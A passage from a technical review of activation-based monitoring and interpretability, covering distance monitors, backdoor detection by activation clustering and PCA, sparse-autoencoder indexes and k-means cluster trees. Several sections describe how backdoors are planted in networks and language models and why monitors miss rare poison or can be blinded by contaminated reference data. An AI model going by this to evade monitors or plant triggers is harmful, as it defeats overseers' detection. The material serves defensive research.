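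The 1 per cent false-alarm rate holds only for familiar conversations. When Feng and colleagues translated harmless conversations into Swahili, the combined monitor flagged 98.4 per cent of them, while the guard alone flagged none. Adding 20 Swahili conversations to the reference data cut the combined monitor's rate to 7.6 per cent.

So few examples can have such a large effect because they change the covariance matrix. If a fraction e of the reference data is shifted by some vector, the variance in that direction increases, which limits the squared distance caused by the shift to about 1/e. The reference data contain at most 85,164 conversations, so adding 20 shifted ones limits that squared distance to about 4,300, within the typical range of 2,500 to 10,000. This is also a risk, because 20 harmful conversations accidentally included in the reference data could make similar ones look ordinary.

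### When unusual inputs are closer

A distance score can also rank inputs backwards. *Useful Features, Backward Scores* (Saghir, 2026) summarised each text by nine numbers describing how the activations of Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, change from layer to layer. It then scored the text by its regularised Mahalanobis distance from a set of 200–250 ordinary texts. On hate speech the score reached an AUROC of 0.444, meaning that hateful texts tended to be closer to this set than other ordinary texts were. A linear classifier trained on labelled examples reached 0.644 with the same nine numbers, so they did contain useful information.

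The cause is a difference in spread. A group's mean squared distance from the reference centre is the squared distance of its own centre from that point plus its variance. Suppose the reference centre is 0, ordinary texts have mean 0 and variance 1, and hateful texts have mean 0.5 and variance 0.36. The mean squared distance is then 1 for ordinary texts and 0.25 + 0.36 = 0.61 for hateful ones, although the centre of the hateful texts is farther away.

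Saghir found the same reversal for toxic comments (0.467) and irony (0.435), but not for spam or jailbreaks. Text length can also distort the scores. One detector adapted from earlier work scored 0.919 on spam, but only 0.530 when Saghir compared spam with ordinary messages of similar length.

*Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge* (2026) stores only harmful queries, because they form a tight cluster while harmless ones vary widely, and treats closeness to them as a warning sign. It uses the model's probabilities for the first output token instead of its activations. This approach loses the main advantage of distance scores, which is that they need no examples of what they are meant to catch.

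### Splitting a class in two to find poisoned data

Clustering is a way to look for unusual data without a trusted reference set. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) uses it to detect backdoors. An attacker might add photographs of stop signs with a sticker to the training data and label them as speed limit signs. The trained network then behaves normally except on stop signs with the sticker. It gives poisoned and correctly labeled examples the same label, but for different reasons, and this difference should be visible in the activations.

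Chen and colleagues collect the activations of the last hidden layer, group them by class, reduce each to 10 numbers and use k-means to split each class into two clusters. With 10 per cent of the data poisoned, this separated poisoned from clean handwritten digits with 99.97 per cent accuracy, compared with 58.6 per cent for clustering the raw pixels. It also reached 100 per cent accuracy on traffic signs with 15 or 33 per cent of the data poisoned, and on film reviews with 10 per cent poisoned.

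K-means splits clean classes too, so a second test has to decide which classes contain poison. The simplest test compares cluster sizes. Clean classes split between about 50/50 and 70/30, so a cluster with much less than 30% of the class is suspicious. Another test uses the silhouette score, which is near 1 for well-separated clusters and near 0 for overlapping ones. It ranged from 0.09 to 0.33 for poisoned classes and from 0.07 to 0.11 for clean ones, so a score between 0.09 and 0.11 could come from either. The most reliable test was to retrain the network without the suspicious cluster and see how it classified the removed examples. The retrained network mostly assigned poisoned examples to their true class.

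Later work found harder cases. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) notes that activations do not separate well when the trigger is subtle, such as a single changed pixel. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) looked at backdoors that arise without an attacker. Silhouette scores could not distinguish sets of images with backdoor examples from clean sets, many of which scored higher.

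### Why k-means misses rare anomalies

Even an obvious anomaly can escape k-means if it is rare, because the algorithm minimises the total squared error and a few points contribute little to it. Suppose the ordinary activations of a class follow a normal distribution with variance s² in their widest direction. Cutting them in half there puts the two centroids at ±s√(2/π), which lowers the squared error by (2/π)s², or 0.64s², per point. Giving a tight group of anomalies its own cluster lowers it by e(1 − e)D² per point, where e is their share of the data and D their distance from the ordinary mean. K-means therefore prefers to isolate the anomalies only if

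D > s √( 2 / (π e(1 − e)) ).

| Share of anomalies | Distance needed |
|---|---|
| 33% | 1.7s |
| 10% | 2.7s |
| 1% | 8.0s |
| 0.1% | 25s |

Chen and colleagues tested poison shares from about 10 to 33 per cent, at which the method needs only a modest separation between anomalies and ordinary data. At 1 per cent, the anomalies must lie 8 standard deviations away. Even at that distance, if the starting centroids are two random data points, both will be ordinary 98 per cent of the time, and the algorithm may settle on a worse split. However, very rare poison may sometimes be harmless, since Chen and colleagues could not create a working backdoor in the traffic-sign network with 10 per cent poison or less.

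More clusters would help, because splitting a cluster that holds 1 per cent of the data reduces the error by only about a hundredth as much. With 100 clusters, anomalies that make up 1 per cent of the data could get their own cluster at a distance of roughly s. But someone would then have to identify the anomalous cluster among 100, and its small size would no longer distinguish it.

Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, make the same criticism of unsupervised methods for language models. They applied principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions of greatest variance, to the activations of a model with a backdoor that makes it obey harmful requests containing a secret trigger. The first two directions clearly separated the triggered prompts when there were 313 among 939, but not when there were 10 among 636. This fits a similar calculation, in which PCA picks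 out the direction of the anomalies only if e(1 − e)D² exceeds the variance s² of competing directions, where e is the fraction of prompts that are anomalous and D is the distance between the means of the two groups. D must therefore exceed 2.1s in the first case and 8.0s in the second.

They also cite AxBench, a benchmark for detecting concepts in activations. When the share of positive examples fell from half to 1 per cent, PCA's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 0.695 to 0.038. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because F1 can fall this much even when a detector gets no worse at telling positives from negatives. A detector that catches 70 per cent of positives and wrongly flags 30 per cent of negatives has an F1 score of 0.70 on balanced data and 0.04 when 1 per cent of examples are positive.

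Their own method takes its directions from the difference between the weights of a fine-tuned model and those of the original, so it needs no anomalous examples. Like a box monitor, it flags an activation whose cosine with any of these directions falls outside the range seen so far. It caught 93 to 100 per cent of triggered prompts, with a false alarm rate under 1 per cent. However, it requires the original model and can find only what fine-tuning added.

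### Searching past decisions

*Monitoring Robustness and Individual Fairness* (Gupta, Henzinger and colleagues, 2025) describes Clemont, a tool that stores every past input with the model's output. It raises an alarm when a new input lies within a fixed radius of an old one but gets a different output. An alarm can reveal that an image classifier changed its label because of slightly altered pixels, or that a model that makes decisions about people treated two similar people differently. Clemont needs no training data, but a model that makes the same mistake every time never triggers an alarm.

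The set of stored inputs grows with every decision, and most search structures are hard to add points to. Clemont therefore scans the most recent inputs one by one and periodically rebuilds an index of the older ones. A plain scan of n inputs with d dimensions takes about d × n steps. A k-d tree, which repeatedly cuts the space in two, takes up to about d × n^(1−1/d) steps, plus d for every match. With 10 million stored inputs, the factor n^(1−1/d) is about 3,200 in 2 dimensions, 2.6 million in 12, 5.1 million in 24 and 9.6 million in 384, so in 384 dimensions the tree is at worst hardly faster than a plain scan.

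Gupta and colleagues found that the plain scan was the fastest method on their robustness and fairness benchmarks, which they attribute to the short histories of at most 48,800 inputs. They also built a grid index that divides each dimension into intervals as wide as the radius and checks neighbouring cells. The grid slowed down the most as the number of dimensions increased.

Parallel computing speeds up the search when distance is defined as the largest difference in any single coordinate. Two inputs are then close only if they are close in every coordinate, so each processor can check a share of the coordinates. For 10,000 photographs, each represented by 150,500 numbers, using 16 parallel threads cut the time per photograph from 37.7 to 0.62 seconds, but the search still needed 65 gigabytes of memory.

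Clemont stores inputs rather than activations. To compare images by meaning, it uses 384-dimensional embeddings from a separate network, DINOv2. The same search could run on the monitored model's activations, but these have 3,584 dimensions, and by the formula above, a k-d tree would save less than 1 per cent of the work of a plain scan.

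## Sparse autoencoder codes used as an inverted index

A plain scan is hard to beat on activations partly because almost every entry of an activation is non-zero, so a search cannot rule out any stored vector in advance. A text document, however, contains only a few of the words in a dictionary, so a search for "bridge" can skip every document without that word. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites each activation as a short list of features from a large vocabulary, and these lists can be indexed the same way as words.

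### Three directions in two dimensions

SAEs rely on the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network represents more features than it has dimensions. Each feature has its own direction fⱼ, and an activation is a sum

x = a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + … + a_m f_m,

where m is much larger than the number of dimensions and almost all the coefficients are zero. So many directions can't all be at right angles, but they can come close. Two random directions in 3,584 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.017, so the features barely disturb one another if only a few are active at once.

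An SAE tries to recover the directions and coefficients from the activations alone. Its encoder turns an activation x into a code z, and its decoder turns the code back into an approximation x̂:

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc),
x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec.

The columns of W_dec are the learned feature directions, usually scaled to length one.

Suppose the encoder and decoder use the same three directions in the plane, d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1) and d₃ = (−0.6, −0.8), and both biases are zero. The activation (3, 1) has dot products of 3, 1 and −2.6 with these directions, so the ReLU gives the code (3, 1, 0), and the decoder returns 3d₁ + d₂ = (3, 1) exactly. The decoder also recovers the activation 5d₃ = (−3, −4) exactly, from the code (0, 0, 5). But the activation 3d₁ + d₃ = (2.4, −0.8) gets the code (2.4, 0, 0), and d₃ is missing from it because d₁ points largely the other way. Superposition works only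 if features that interfere this strongly rarely occur together.

Training adjusts all the weights to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|z₁| + … + |z_m|).

The second term keeps most of the code at zero, but it also makes the remaining coefficients too small. With λ = 0.2, the exact code (3, 1, 0) has a loss of 0.80, while the slightly wrong code (2.9, 0.9, 0) has a loss of only 0.78. The TopK variant, which goes back to *k-Sparse Autoencoders* (2013), avoids this by dropping the penalty. It keeps the k largest coefficients and sets the others to zero. According to Barez and colleagues, values of k between 32 and 150 are common. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B with 73,728 features, 32 times the model's number of dimensions. Each SAE took about 12 hours to train on one GPU.

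### K-means as the extreme case

An SAE reduces to k-means if its code may have only one non-zero entry and that entry must equal 1. The decoder then returns one of its columns unchanged, and the columns that minimise the squared error are the cluster means. *SplInterp* (2025) therefore describes SAEs as a generalisation of a "k-means autoencoder".

If the three directions above were centroids, k-means would replace (3, 1) with (1, 0), giving a squared error of 5. TopK with k = 1 also scales the chosen direction by a coefficient, which gives (3, 0) and a squared error of 1. With k = 2, the error is zero.

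Real centroids would lie closer to the data, but k-means would still need a separate one for every combination of properties. If texts vary in topic, language and tone, with ten possibilities for each, k-means would need 1,000 centroids, while an SAE could represent the same combinations with 30 directions, three active at a time. An SAE with 32,768 features, 16 active at a time, has about 8 × 10^58 possible combinations. But a person has to read 16 explanations to understand one of its activations, whereas a cluster has a single label.

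### Lists of texts

For each feature, an inverted index lists the texts where it fires and how strongly, like the index at the back of a book.

| Feature | Texts in which it fires (strength) |
|---|---|
| Bridges | 2 (3.0), 7 (1.2) |
| Buying and purchases | 1 (0.8), 2 (0.5), 9 (2.1) |
| Archaeology | 4 (1.7), 7 (0.9) |

A query about buying a bridge reads only the top two lists. Text 2 appears in both, and the search skips text 4. With a million texts and features that each fire in 0.1 per cent of them, a query with 50 active features reads 50,000 entries, while a plain scan of a million 3,584-dimensional vectors takes 3.6 billion multiplications. But a feature that fires in half of the texts adds a list of 500,000 entries, so the amount of work saved depends on how common the query's features are.

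A researcher can also read a list directly to see where a feature occurs. The list may omit some texts, with nothing in the index to show that they are missing, because of a fault called absorption. In an example from Barez and colleagues, a feature for words that start with S may fail to fire on "short" because a feature specific to that word has taken over part of the first feature's direction.

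### Latent Terms and the BM25 formula

Clavié, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Terms*, built an index of this kind for text search. They used retrieval models, which are language models trained to give a question and a text that answers it similar vectors. They left these models unchanged and trained a TopK SAE on their final-layer activations on ordinary web text, with 32,768 features and 16 active per token. To index a text, they sum each feature's activations over all tokens and take the square root, so a feature that fires three times with strengths 1, 3 and 5 gets the weight 3.

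They rank texts with BM25, a formula from the 1990s that search engines still use for words. For a query Q and a text D, the score is the sum over all features j in the query of

w_j(Q) × IDF(j) × w_j(D)(k₁ + 1) / (w_j(D) + k₁K),

where w_j is the weight of the feature, K = 1 − b + b × (length of D / average length), and

IDF(j) = log( (N − n_j + 0.5) / (n_j + 0.5) )

for N texts, of which n_j contain the feature. With ordinary words, w_j(D) is the number of times the word occurs in the text.

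The IDF factor is larger for rare features. Among 1,000 texts, a feature that fires in 10 has an IDF of 4.5 and one that fires in 400 has an IDF of 0.4. The fraction limits the effect of repetition. At the default setting k₁ = 8 and for a text of average length, it equals 1 for a weight of 1 and 6 for a weight of 16, and it never exceeds 9. K keeps long texts from scoring higher merely because they contain more.

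Clavié and colleagues tested the method on BEIR, a collection of 15 retrieval datasets on subjects such as finance, Covid-19 and fact-checking, and on LIMIT, which exposes the weaknesses of storing one vector per text. The BEIR figures are nDCG@10, which is 1 when the top ten results are in the ideal order. The LIMIT figures are the share of relevant texts that appear in the first 20 results.

| Retrieval model | BEIR, own scoring | BEIR, Latent Terms | LIMIT, own scoring | LIMIT, Latent Terms |
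|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 0.415 | 0.474 | 0.027 | 0.510 |
| Nomic | 0.521 | 0.526 | – | – |
| GTE-ModernColBERT | 0.547 | 0.500 | 0.857 | 0.832 |

Contriever and Nomic normally do dense search, which compares one vector per text, while GTE-ModernColBERT keeps a vector for every token. BM25 on ordinary words scores 0.419 on BEIR and 0.949 on LIMIT.

Latent Terms greatly improves on Contriever's own scoring but only roughly matches that of Nomic, a stronger dense model. It beat Nomic's scoring on eight datasets, lost on six and tied on one. Clavié and colleagues also tuned the BM25 settings to each dataset. On the 14 datasets with results for both versions, Latent Terms averages 0.536 with tuning and 0.527 without, while Nomic's own scoring averages 0.530. Latent Terms scores below the model that keeps every token's vector, which suggests that the sparse codes discard some useful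 information.

BM25 suits these features because their frequencies resemble those of words: a few are very common and many are rare. When Clavié and colleagues replaced BM25 with a plain dot product on five datasets, the average score fell from 0.582 to 0.381. By their count, about a third of the features respond to a particular word, such as "bridge", a tenth to a narrow idea, such as buying, and most of the others to a broad topic, such as archaeology.

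They did not study speed closely. The most common features have the longest lists, so dropping them would save the most work. Dropping the most common 1 per cent lowered nDCG@10 on a large collection of web passages only from 0.410 to 0.405, but dropping the most common 10 per cent lowered it to 0.376.

Retrieval quality also depends on the underlying model. With BERT, an older language model without retrieval training, the BEIR average was only 0.245. An index of SAE features from an ordinary language model can still show where a feature fires, but it may be poor at finding texts that answer a question.

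### Sorting sentences of reasoning

A very small SAE works almost like a clustering method. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, used such SAEs to identify the kinds of steps language models take when they reason at length before answering. They averaged the activations of the tokens in each sentence and trained TopK SAEs on these averages with 5 to 50 features, far fewer than the number of dimensions in the activations (1,536 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, for example). With so few features, the SAE has to pick out the main ways sentences differ.

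To name each feature, Venhoff and colleagues gave a language model the 100 sentences that activated the feature most strongly and 100 random ones from the same category. A language model also scored each set of categories on whether the descriptions could be used to sort sentences, how confidently sentences could be matched to categories, and how little the categories overlapped. Across nine reasoning models, the scores rose with the number of categories but levelled off at around 10 to 20. The team chose 5 to 15 categories per model. For one model, 14 of 15 categories matched labels written by people.

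They then tested whether the categories could help the base model, the version without reasoning training, to reason. For each category they trained a vector that pushes the base model towards that kind of step. The base model generated the answer, and wherever the two models predicted different next tokens, they used the SAE's strongest feature in the reasoning model to choose which vector to add. For reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning, this closed about 76 per cent of the gap in mathematics scores between the base and reasoning models, while steering only 5 to 12 per cent of tokens. For models trained to imitate another model's reasoning, it closed only 11 per cent.

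The categories account for only part of the 76 per cent, because the combined system also consults the reasoning model to decide when to intervene. The same help was available in the 11 per cent case, so it can't explain the higher figure by itself. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use skills it already has.

### Browsing tens of thousands of features

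Most SAEs have far too many features to read through. Marcílio-Jr and Eler (2026), in *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models*, built Concept Explorer to browse them and tried it on 36,864 features from the small model SmolLM2. A language model wrote a short explanation of each feature from the 16 passages that activated it most. Another model turned the explanations into vectors, and a layered version of UMAP arranged them on a plane.

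The top layer shows only landmarks, which are explanations that random walks through the neighbour graph visit often. Selecting a landmark opens a map of the features it represents. One landmark, for symbols and markers, opened into 20 features, including groups for programming tokens, placeholders and list separators. Marcílio-Jr and Eler present this only as a worked example and did not test whether the map helps people find features faster. Because the map is built only from the explanations, two features with similar descriptions will be neighbours even if they fire on different texts, and a feature with a wrong description will be misplaced.

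### Different seeds, different features

The random seed used to initialize an SAE's weights affects which features it learns. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) paired the features of SAEs that differed only in their seed. They counted a pair as shared if the cosine similarity was at least 0.7 both between the two encoder directions and between the two decoder directions. On Pythia-160M, 42 per cent of 32,768 features were shared, compared with 30 per cent of 131,072 features on Llama 3 8B. Larger SAEs shared a smaller fraction of their features, and longer training increased the fraction. Many of the unshared features had good explanations, so any single SAE probably misses some meaningful ones.

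Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) reply in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* that the features that vary between SAEs matter less. They trained 96 SAEs, each with 16,384 features, on GPT-2. On average, a feature from one SAE reappeared in another about 75 per cent of the time, judged only by its decoder direction. Features that almost never reappeared mostly responded to fragments of words, capital letters or punctuation. Removing these features damaged GPT-2's predictions much less than removing a quarter as many stable ones. The researchers chose that ratio because stable features fire more often.

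They also found that the unstable features of different SAEs lie in much the same subspace, so the SAEs may be describing the same region with different axes. The subspace's effective dimension is about 60 per cent of the full space's, however, which weakens this evidence. More practically, they pooled features from several SAEs, kept those that reappeared most, and built a more stable SAE that reconstructed activations nearly as well.

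Seed dependence is a serious problem for anyone who wants a complete list of what a model represents. It matters less for an index, because texts and queries only have to be encoded with the same SAE. Small SAEs are more stable across seeds. When Venhoff and colleagues retrained a 15-feature SAE with five seeds, 93 per cent of the features matched.

### Features that switch off

An index also needs similar inputs to activate similar features. In *Beyond a Bag of Features*, Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) compared the features active on a noun in sentences such as "This is a shovel" and "This is a yellow shovel". Adding the adjective typically switched off between 20 and 60 per cent of the noun's original features, and further adjectives switched off more. If features worked like independent labels, an adjective would add some and remove none. A TopK SAE has to drop an old feature for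 every new one, but SAEs without a fixed limit on the number of active features behaved similarly.

They also measured the similarity of two words by the number of features active for both, divided by the number active for either. Clusters based on this measure matched human categories, such as birds, slightly less well than clusters based on the cosine similarity of the original activations. Within a category, the measure was almost unrelated to people's judgments of how typical each member is.

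Some of the lost features may still be available to the model. In the middle layers, about 60 per cent of them had been active at an earlier layer. Most of these had an encoder value close to zero when they disappeared, meaning the activation no longer pointed in their direction, and few had strongly negative values. Latent Terms is probably less affected by this problem because it adds up features over a whole text, so a feature that is missing on one word may fire on another. A search for single tokens with the same features can't use other words to make up for a missing feature.

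### Concepts that curve

Some concepts don't correspond to a single direction. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, found that activations of Llama 3.1 8B for days of the week, temperatures, years and colours lie along curves or curved surfaces. Ideally, a small fixed group of features would span the space that contains the curve, and their strengths would show an activation's position on the curve. An SAE can also have each feature respond to one stretch of the curve.

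The five types of SAE they trained did something in between, which they call dilution. They spread each concept over many partly redundant features, far more than the number of dimensions in the space containing the concept's curve. When the concept was the year, some features responded to the last digit, and so fired on every tenth year, while others responded to the decade. Someone who looked up one of these features in an inverted index would find a strange selection of years and no general entry for dates.

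Bhalla and colleagues argue that this explains some of the other complaints. A curve can be cut into pieces in many equally good ways, so different seeds should be expected to produce different features. Their remedy is to regroup the features by which ones fire together. They write sᵢ = 1 if feature i is active and −1 if it is not, and fit a model in which a pattern of active features has a probability proportional to

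exp( Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ ).

The numbers hᵢ account for how often each feature fires. Jᵢⱼ is positive if two features tend to fire together for reasons the other features don't explain, and negative if they tend not to fire together, as with features for different stretches of a curve. Grouping features with strong links of either sign recovered temperature, colours and political bias, and revealed a group for degrees of measurement uncertainty in scientific texts. Grouping features by the similarity of their directions did not work, although that comparison covered only three features for each of three concepts. Bhalla and colleagues call regrouping a workaround.

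### Random models and random directions

SAE features can appear meaningful even when the model they come from is untrained. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. A language model wrote an explanation of each feature, then used it to judge whether marked words in new texts activated the feature. For the larger models, the scores for these judgments were close to those for trained models.

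Heap and colleagues also found a difference that does not show up in these scores. Features from random models mostly fired on one or a few particular tokens, even in late layers, while features from trained models fired on a wider range of tokens in later layers. Language consists of distinct, mostly rare words, and a random network may pass this structure on. If so, an SAE that finds features for single words describes the network correctly, but the network has little structure of its own to describe. A comment in the LessWrong discussion *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* relays a reply from Adam Karvonen and other SAE researchers, who accept the result but attribute part of it to the automatic explanation method.

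Korznikov and colleagues kept the language model intact and instead restricted the SAE by fixing parts of it at random values. These SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 for making targeted changes to the model's answers, while fully trained SAEs scored 0.90 and 0.72. One of the restricted versions was only partly random, because its directions could move during training as long as they kept a cosine of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. A direction could therefore still reach a cosine of 0.6 with a useful direction at right angles to its starting point, far more than chance would give in 2,304 dimensions.

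Their test on artificial data is stronger evidence. They built activations from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, some common and some very rare. All four types of SAE accounted for about 71 per cent of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the directions, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43 per cent. Almost all the recovered directions were common. If real SAEs behave the same way, an index built on them will tend to lack entries for the rarest properties.

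Benchmarks may also be too crude to distinguish good SAEs from bad ones. Chanin audited the standard set in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* and found two of its measures unfit for use and the others noisier than researchers had assumed. But SAEs have also disappointed on practical tasks. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* reports that probes built on SAE features did not consistently outperform simple methods that don't use SAEs.

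Learned features do beat random ones when used for search. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) compared an SAE of 131,072 features with the same number of random directions, using the same IDF weighting and nearly the same average number of active features per token. The random directions did clearly worse, so sparsity and a preference for rare features are not enough to explain the SAE's results. The comparison was imperfect, because half of the tokens had 50 or fewer active random features, against an average of about 123, and 11 per cent of the random features never fired on the sample used to set the threshold.

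## Trees and paths of k-means clusters

An SAE describes each token by a list of features, while k-means puts it in one cluster, so an index needs only one cluster number per token. Motio, a tool released in 2026, uses these numbers to search the activations of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open language model.

### From 25 million activations to 2,048 clusters

Motio's developer took 50,000 documents from The Pile, dropped those shorter than 512 tokens and cut the rest to that length. Saving the residual stream at layer 20 for every token except the first gave nearly 25 million activations of 3,584 numbers each. K-means first divided a random sample of one million activations, centred and scaled to length one, into 64 clusters. It then split each cluster in two, using only that cluster's members, and five rounds of splitting produced 64 × 2^5 = 2,048 clusters.

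Splitting in stages saves a lot of computation. Ordinary k-means with 2,048 centroids compares every activation with all of them in each round. The tree compares each activation with 64 centroids at the first stage and two at each of the next five, or 74 in total. But if an early split separates similar activations, later splits can't reunite them.

Each cluster has an identifier that gives its place in the tree. In 46.01110, the 46 is one of the first 64 clusters, numbered from 0 to 63, and each later digit shows which half of a split the cluster belongs to. Removing digits from the right gives larger clusters. For example, 46.0111 contains 46.01110 and 46.01111, and 46 contains 32 of the final clusters. The first number is arbitrary, so clusters 46 and 47 need not be similar. Each final cluster's identifier takes 11 bits, so the identifiers for all 25 million activations fit in 34 megabytes,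 compared with 179 gigabytes for the activations themselves.

After training, Motio's developer assigned all 25 million activations directly to the nearest of the 2,048 final centroids, without going down the tree. An activation can therefore end up on a different branch than it would have by going down the tree. For example, suppose the points lie on a line. Cluster A has its centroid at 0 and splits into clusters with centroids at −4 and 4, while cluster B has its centroid at 10 and splits into clusters with centroids at 8 and 20. A point at 5.5 is nearer to B's centroid than to A's, but its nearest final centroid is 4, which belongs to A.

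### Browsing the tree and searching for sequences

Many of the first 64 clusters already have an obvious theme, such as adjectives, place names or drug codes. Some also split sensibly. For example, cluster 14, which holds nouns, splits into physical things (14.0) and social or abstract ones (14.1). Cluster 14.0 then splits into spaces and objects, and 14.1 into groups and concepts. But "is", "was" and "are" appear on both sides of the verb cluster's first split, because k-means divides a cluster even where the data have no gap.

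K-means also tends to produce clusters of similar size, even though a few words are very common and most are rare. *Recovering the Zipfian Distribution in Unsupervised Term Discovery* (2026) found this in recordings of speech, where methods that build clusters by merging recovered the vocabulary better than k-means. In Motio, the common word "in" fills several clusters. One contains "in" after a verb, another "in" in medical texts and a third "in" at the start of a sentence. This can be useful because a plain word search would not separate these uses.

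A query can also chain clusters. For example, 2.01011 contains "was" and "were", 46.01110 contains verbs such as "inaugurated", and 28.01010 contains "in" after a verb. Searching for the three in that order returns passages in which consecutive tokens belong to these clusters, ranked by how close their activations are to the centroids. There are 2,048³, or 8.6 billion, possible chains of three, so at most 0.3 per cent of them can occur among 25 million tokens. Motio therefore marks the clusters that can be added to a query that will still return results.

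Motio's developer found that searching for such chains very often returns coherent passages. This is weak evidence that the clusters capture more than wording, because searching for the phrase "was inaugurated in" would also return coherent passages.

### Telling clusters from decoys

To measure coherence, Motio's developer gave a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, two sets of 20 short passages, each with one token marked. In the real set, all the marked tokens came from the same cluster. In the decoy set, each came from a different cluster. Gemini had to pick the real set, so guessing would be right half the time. It was right about 97 per cent of the time for clusters and 79 per cent for the features of an SAE trained on the same layer. There were 500 trials for each level of the tree and for the SAE, so the gap is too large to be due to chance. Accuracy was already close to its maximum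 with 64 clusters.

However, the passages were chosen more strictly for first-level clusters than for SAE features. Motio's developer used the 20 examples closest to each centroid and the 20 that activated each SAE feature most strongly. There were about 161,000 candidates per first-level cluster but only about 39 per SAE feature, because the SAE had 65,536 features and its sample was smaller.

| | Candidates, on average | Share represented by the top 20 |
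|---|---|---|
| First-level cluster (64) | 161,000 | 0.01% |
| Final cluster (2,048) | 5,000 | 0.4% |
| SAE feature (65,536) | 39 | 51% |

The developer suggests that this explains the SAE's lower score, since weak activations of a feature are often hard to interpret. To make the top 20 examples of an SAE feature as selective as those of a final cluster, the SAE sample would have to be about 130 times larger. An easier check would be to draw the cluster examples at random from the nearer half of each cluster.

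Clusters that contain a single word also do well on this test. Twenty passages with "in" marked are easy to tell from twenty with different words marked, so a program that grouped tokens by spelling, without using activations, should score close to 100 per cent. The 97 per cent score therefore shows that the cluster centres are consistent, but not that the activations captured anything beyond the words themselves.

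### Replacing an activation with a centroid

In another experiment, Motio's developer changed an activation while the model ran. Let a be the activation of the last token in a prompt, μ the average activation and c a cluster's centroid, measured from μ. The replacement is

μ + ‖a − μ‖ · c / ‖c‖,

which points in the centroid's direction from the average and lies as far from the average as the original did. The model then writes on from the changed activation.

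One prompt ended in "import java", the start of a line of Java code. Normally the model continued with a package from Java's own library. With the centroid of a cluster for the word "org" in import lines, it continued with ".jboss.modules.ModuleIdentifier", as if the prompt had ended in "import org". Another prompt ended mid-sentence, after "was". With the centroid for full stops, the model began a new sentence with a capital letter.

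These are the only two examples shown, with no success rate over a larger set of clusters and no comparison with other replacements. The most useful comparison would be with the activation of a single "org" from another text, which might well have the same effect. If it did, the experiment would show that the centroid is a fair substitute for its members, but not that grouping them reveals anything new about the model.

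### Earlier clusterings

Since at least 1990, researchers have clustered activations to find out what a network has learned. That year, Elman trained a small network to predict the next word in sentences of two or three words, then clustered its activations hierarchically. The clusters separated nouns from verbs, animate nouns from inanimate ones, and verbs that need an object from those that don't, though Elman had not given the network these categories.

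Dalvi, Khan and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT*, did the same for a much larger language model. They started with about 210,000 words, each in its own cluster, and repeatedly made the merger that least increased the squared distances within clusters, until 1,000 clusters remained. Three people examined 279 of the clusters from the last layer and judged 243 (87 per cent) meaningful. Some distinctions were fine. For example, decimal numbers used as percentages formed one cluster, and those used for sums of money formed the neighbouring one. Merging needs the distances between all pairs, which took about 400 gigabytes of memory for 200,000 activations. For 25 million it would take over 6 million gigabytes, which is a good reason for Motio to split clusters instead.

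*Neural Activation Patterns (NAPs)* (Bäuerle, Jönsson and Ropinski, 2022) clusters the activations of image networks with HDBSCAN, which finds dense groups of points and leaves the rest unclustered. It also follows single images from layer to layer. A photograph of a moving van first fell into a cluster of objects in nature, then into one of vehicles and finally into one of moving vans. Eight practitioners mostly agreed on names for the clusters they saw, but Bäuerle and colleagues warn that a concept people agree on may not reflect what the network responds to.

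In *Refining Neural Activation Patterns for Layer-Level Concept Discovery in Neural Network-Based Receivers*, Tuononen, Vu and colleagues (2025) later applied the method to ResNet-50, an image network, with the recommended settings. It left between 73 and 95 per cent of the images unclustered. In a network that decodes radio signals, they found no distinct groups, only a continuous band of activations ordered by signal-to-noise ratio. K-means would have divided this band at arbitrary borders, and its output would not have shown that they were arbitrary.

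### Paths through the layers

In *Cluster Paths*, Kroeger and Bindschaedler (2025) run k-means separately at several layers and describe each input by the cluster it falls into at each one. An input in cluster 2 at the first of these layers, cluster 5 at the next and cluster 1 at the last has the path 2→5→1. Each number in a path describes a different activation of the same input, whereas the digits of a Motio identifier describe a single activation more and more precisely.

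They use four measures to judge a set of paths.

| Measure | How it is calculated |
|---|---|
| Complexity | The numbers of clusters in all the layers, multiplied together |
| Weighted purity | The share of inputs that belong to the most common class on their path |
| Faithfulness | The share of inputs for which a separate classifier, given only the path, predicts the network's answer |
| Agreement | The average share of layers in which an input keeps its cluster after a small disturbance |

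Kroeger and Bindschaedler's first test used a network with a known fault. They took CIFAR-10 photographs of cats and dogs, and usually added a red patch to the cats and a blue one to the dogs. The trained network classified 96.5 per cent of such images correctly, but only 54 per cent when the colours were random, so it had learned to rely on the patch. They clustered four layers into 2, 2, 2 and 3 clusters, which allows 24 paths. Three of those paths covered 9,997 of 10,000 images.

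| Path | Cats | Dogs | Patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0→1→1→1 | 52 | 4,526 | 4,576 blue, 2 red |
| 1→0→0→0 | 4,531 | 41 | almost all red |
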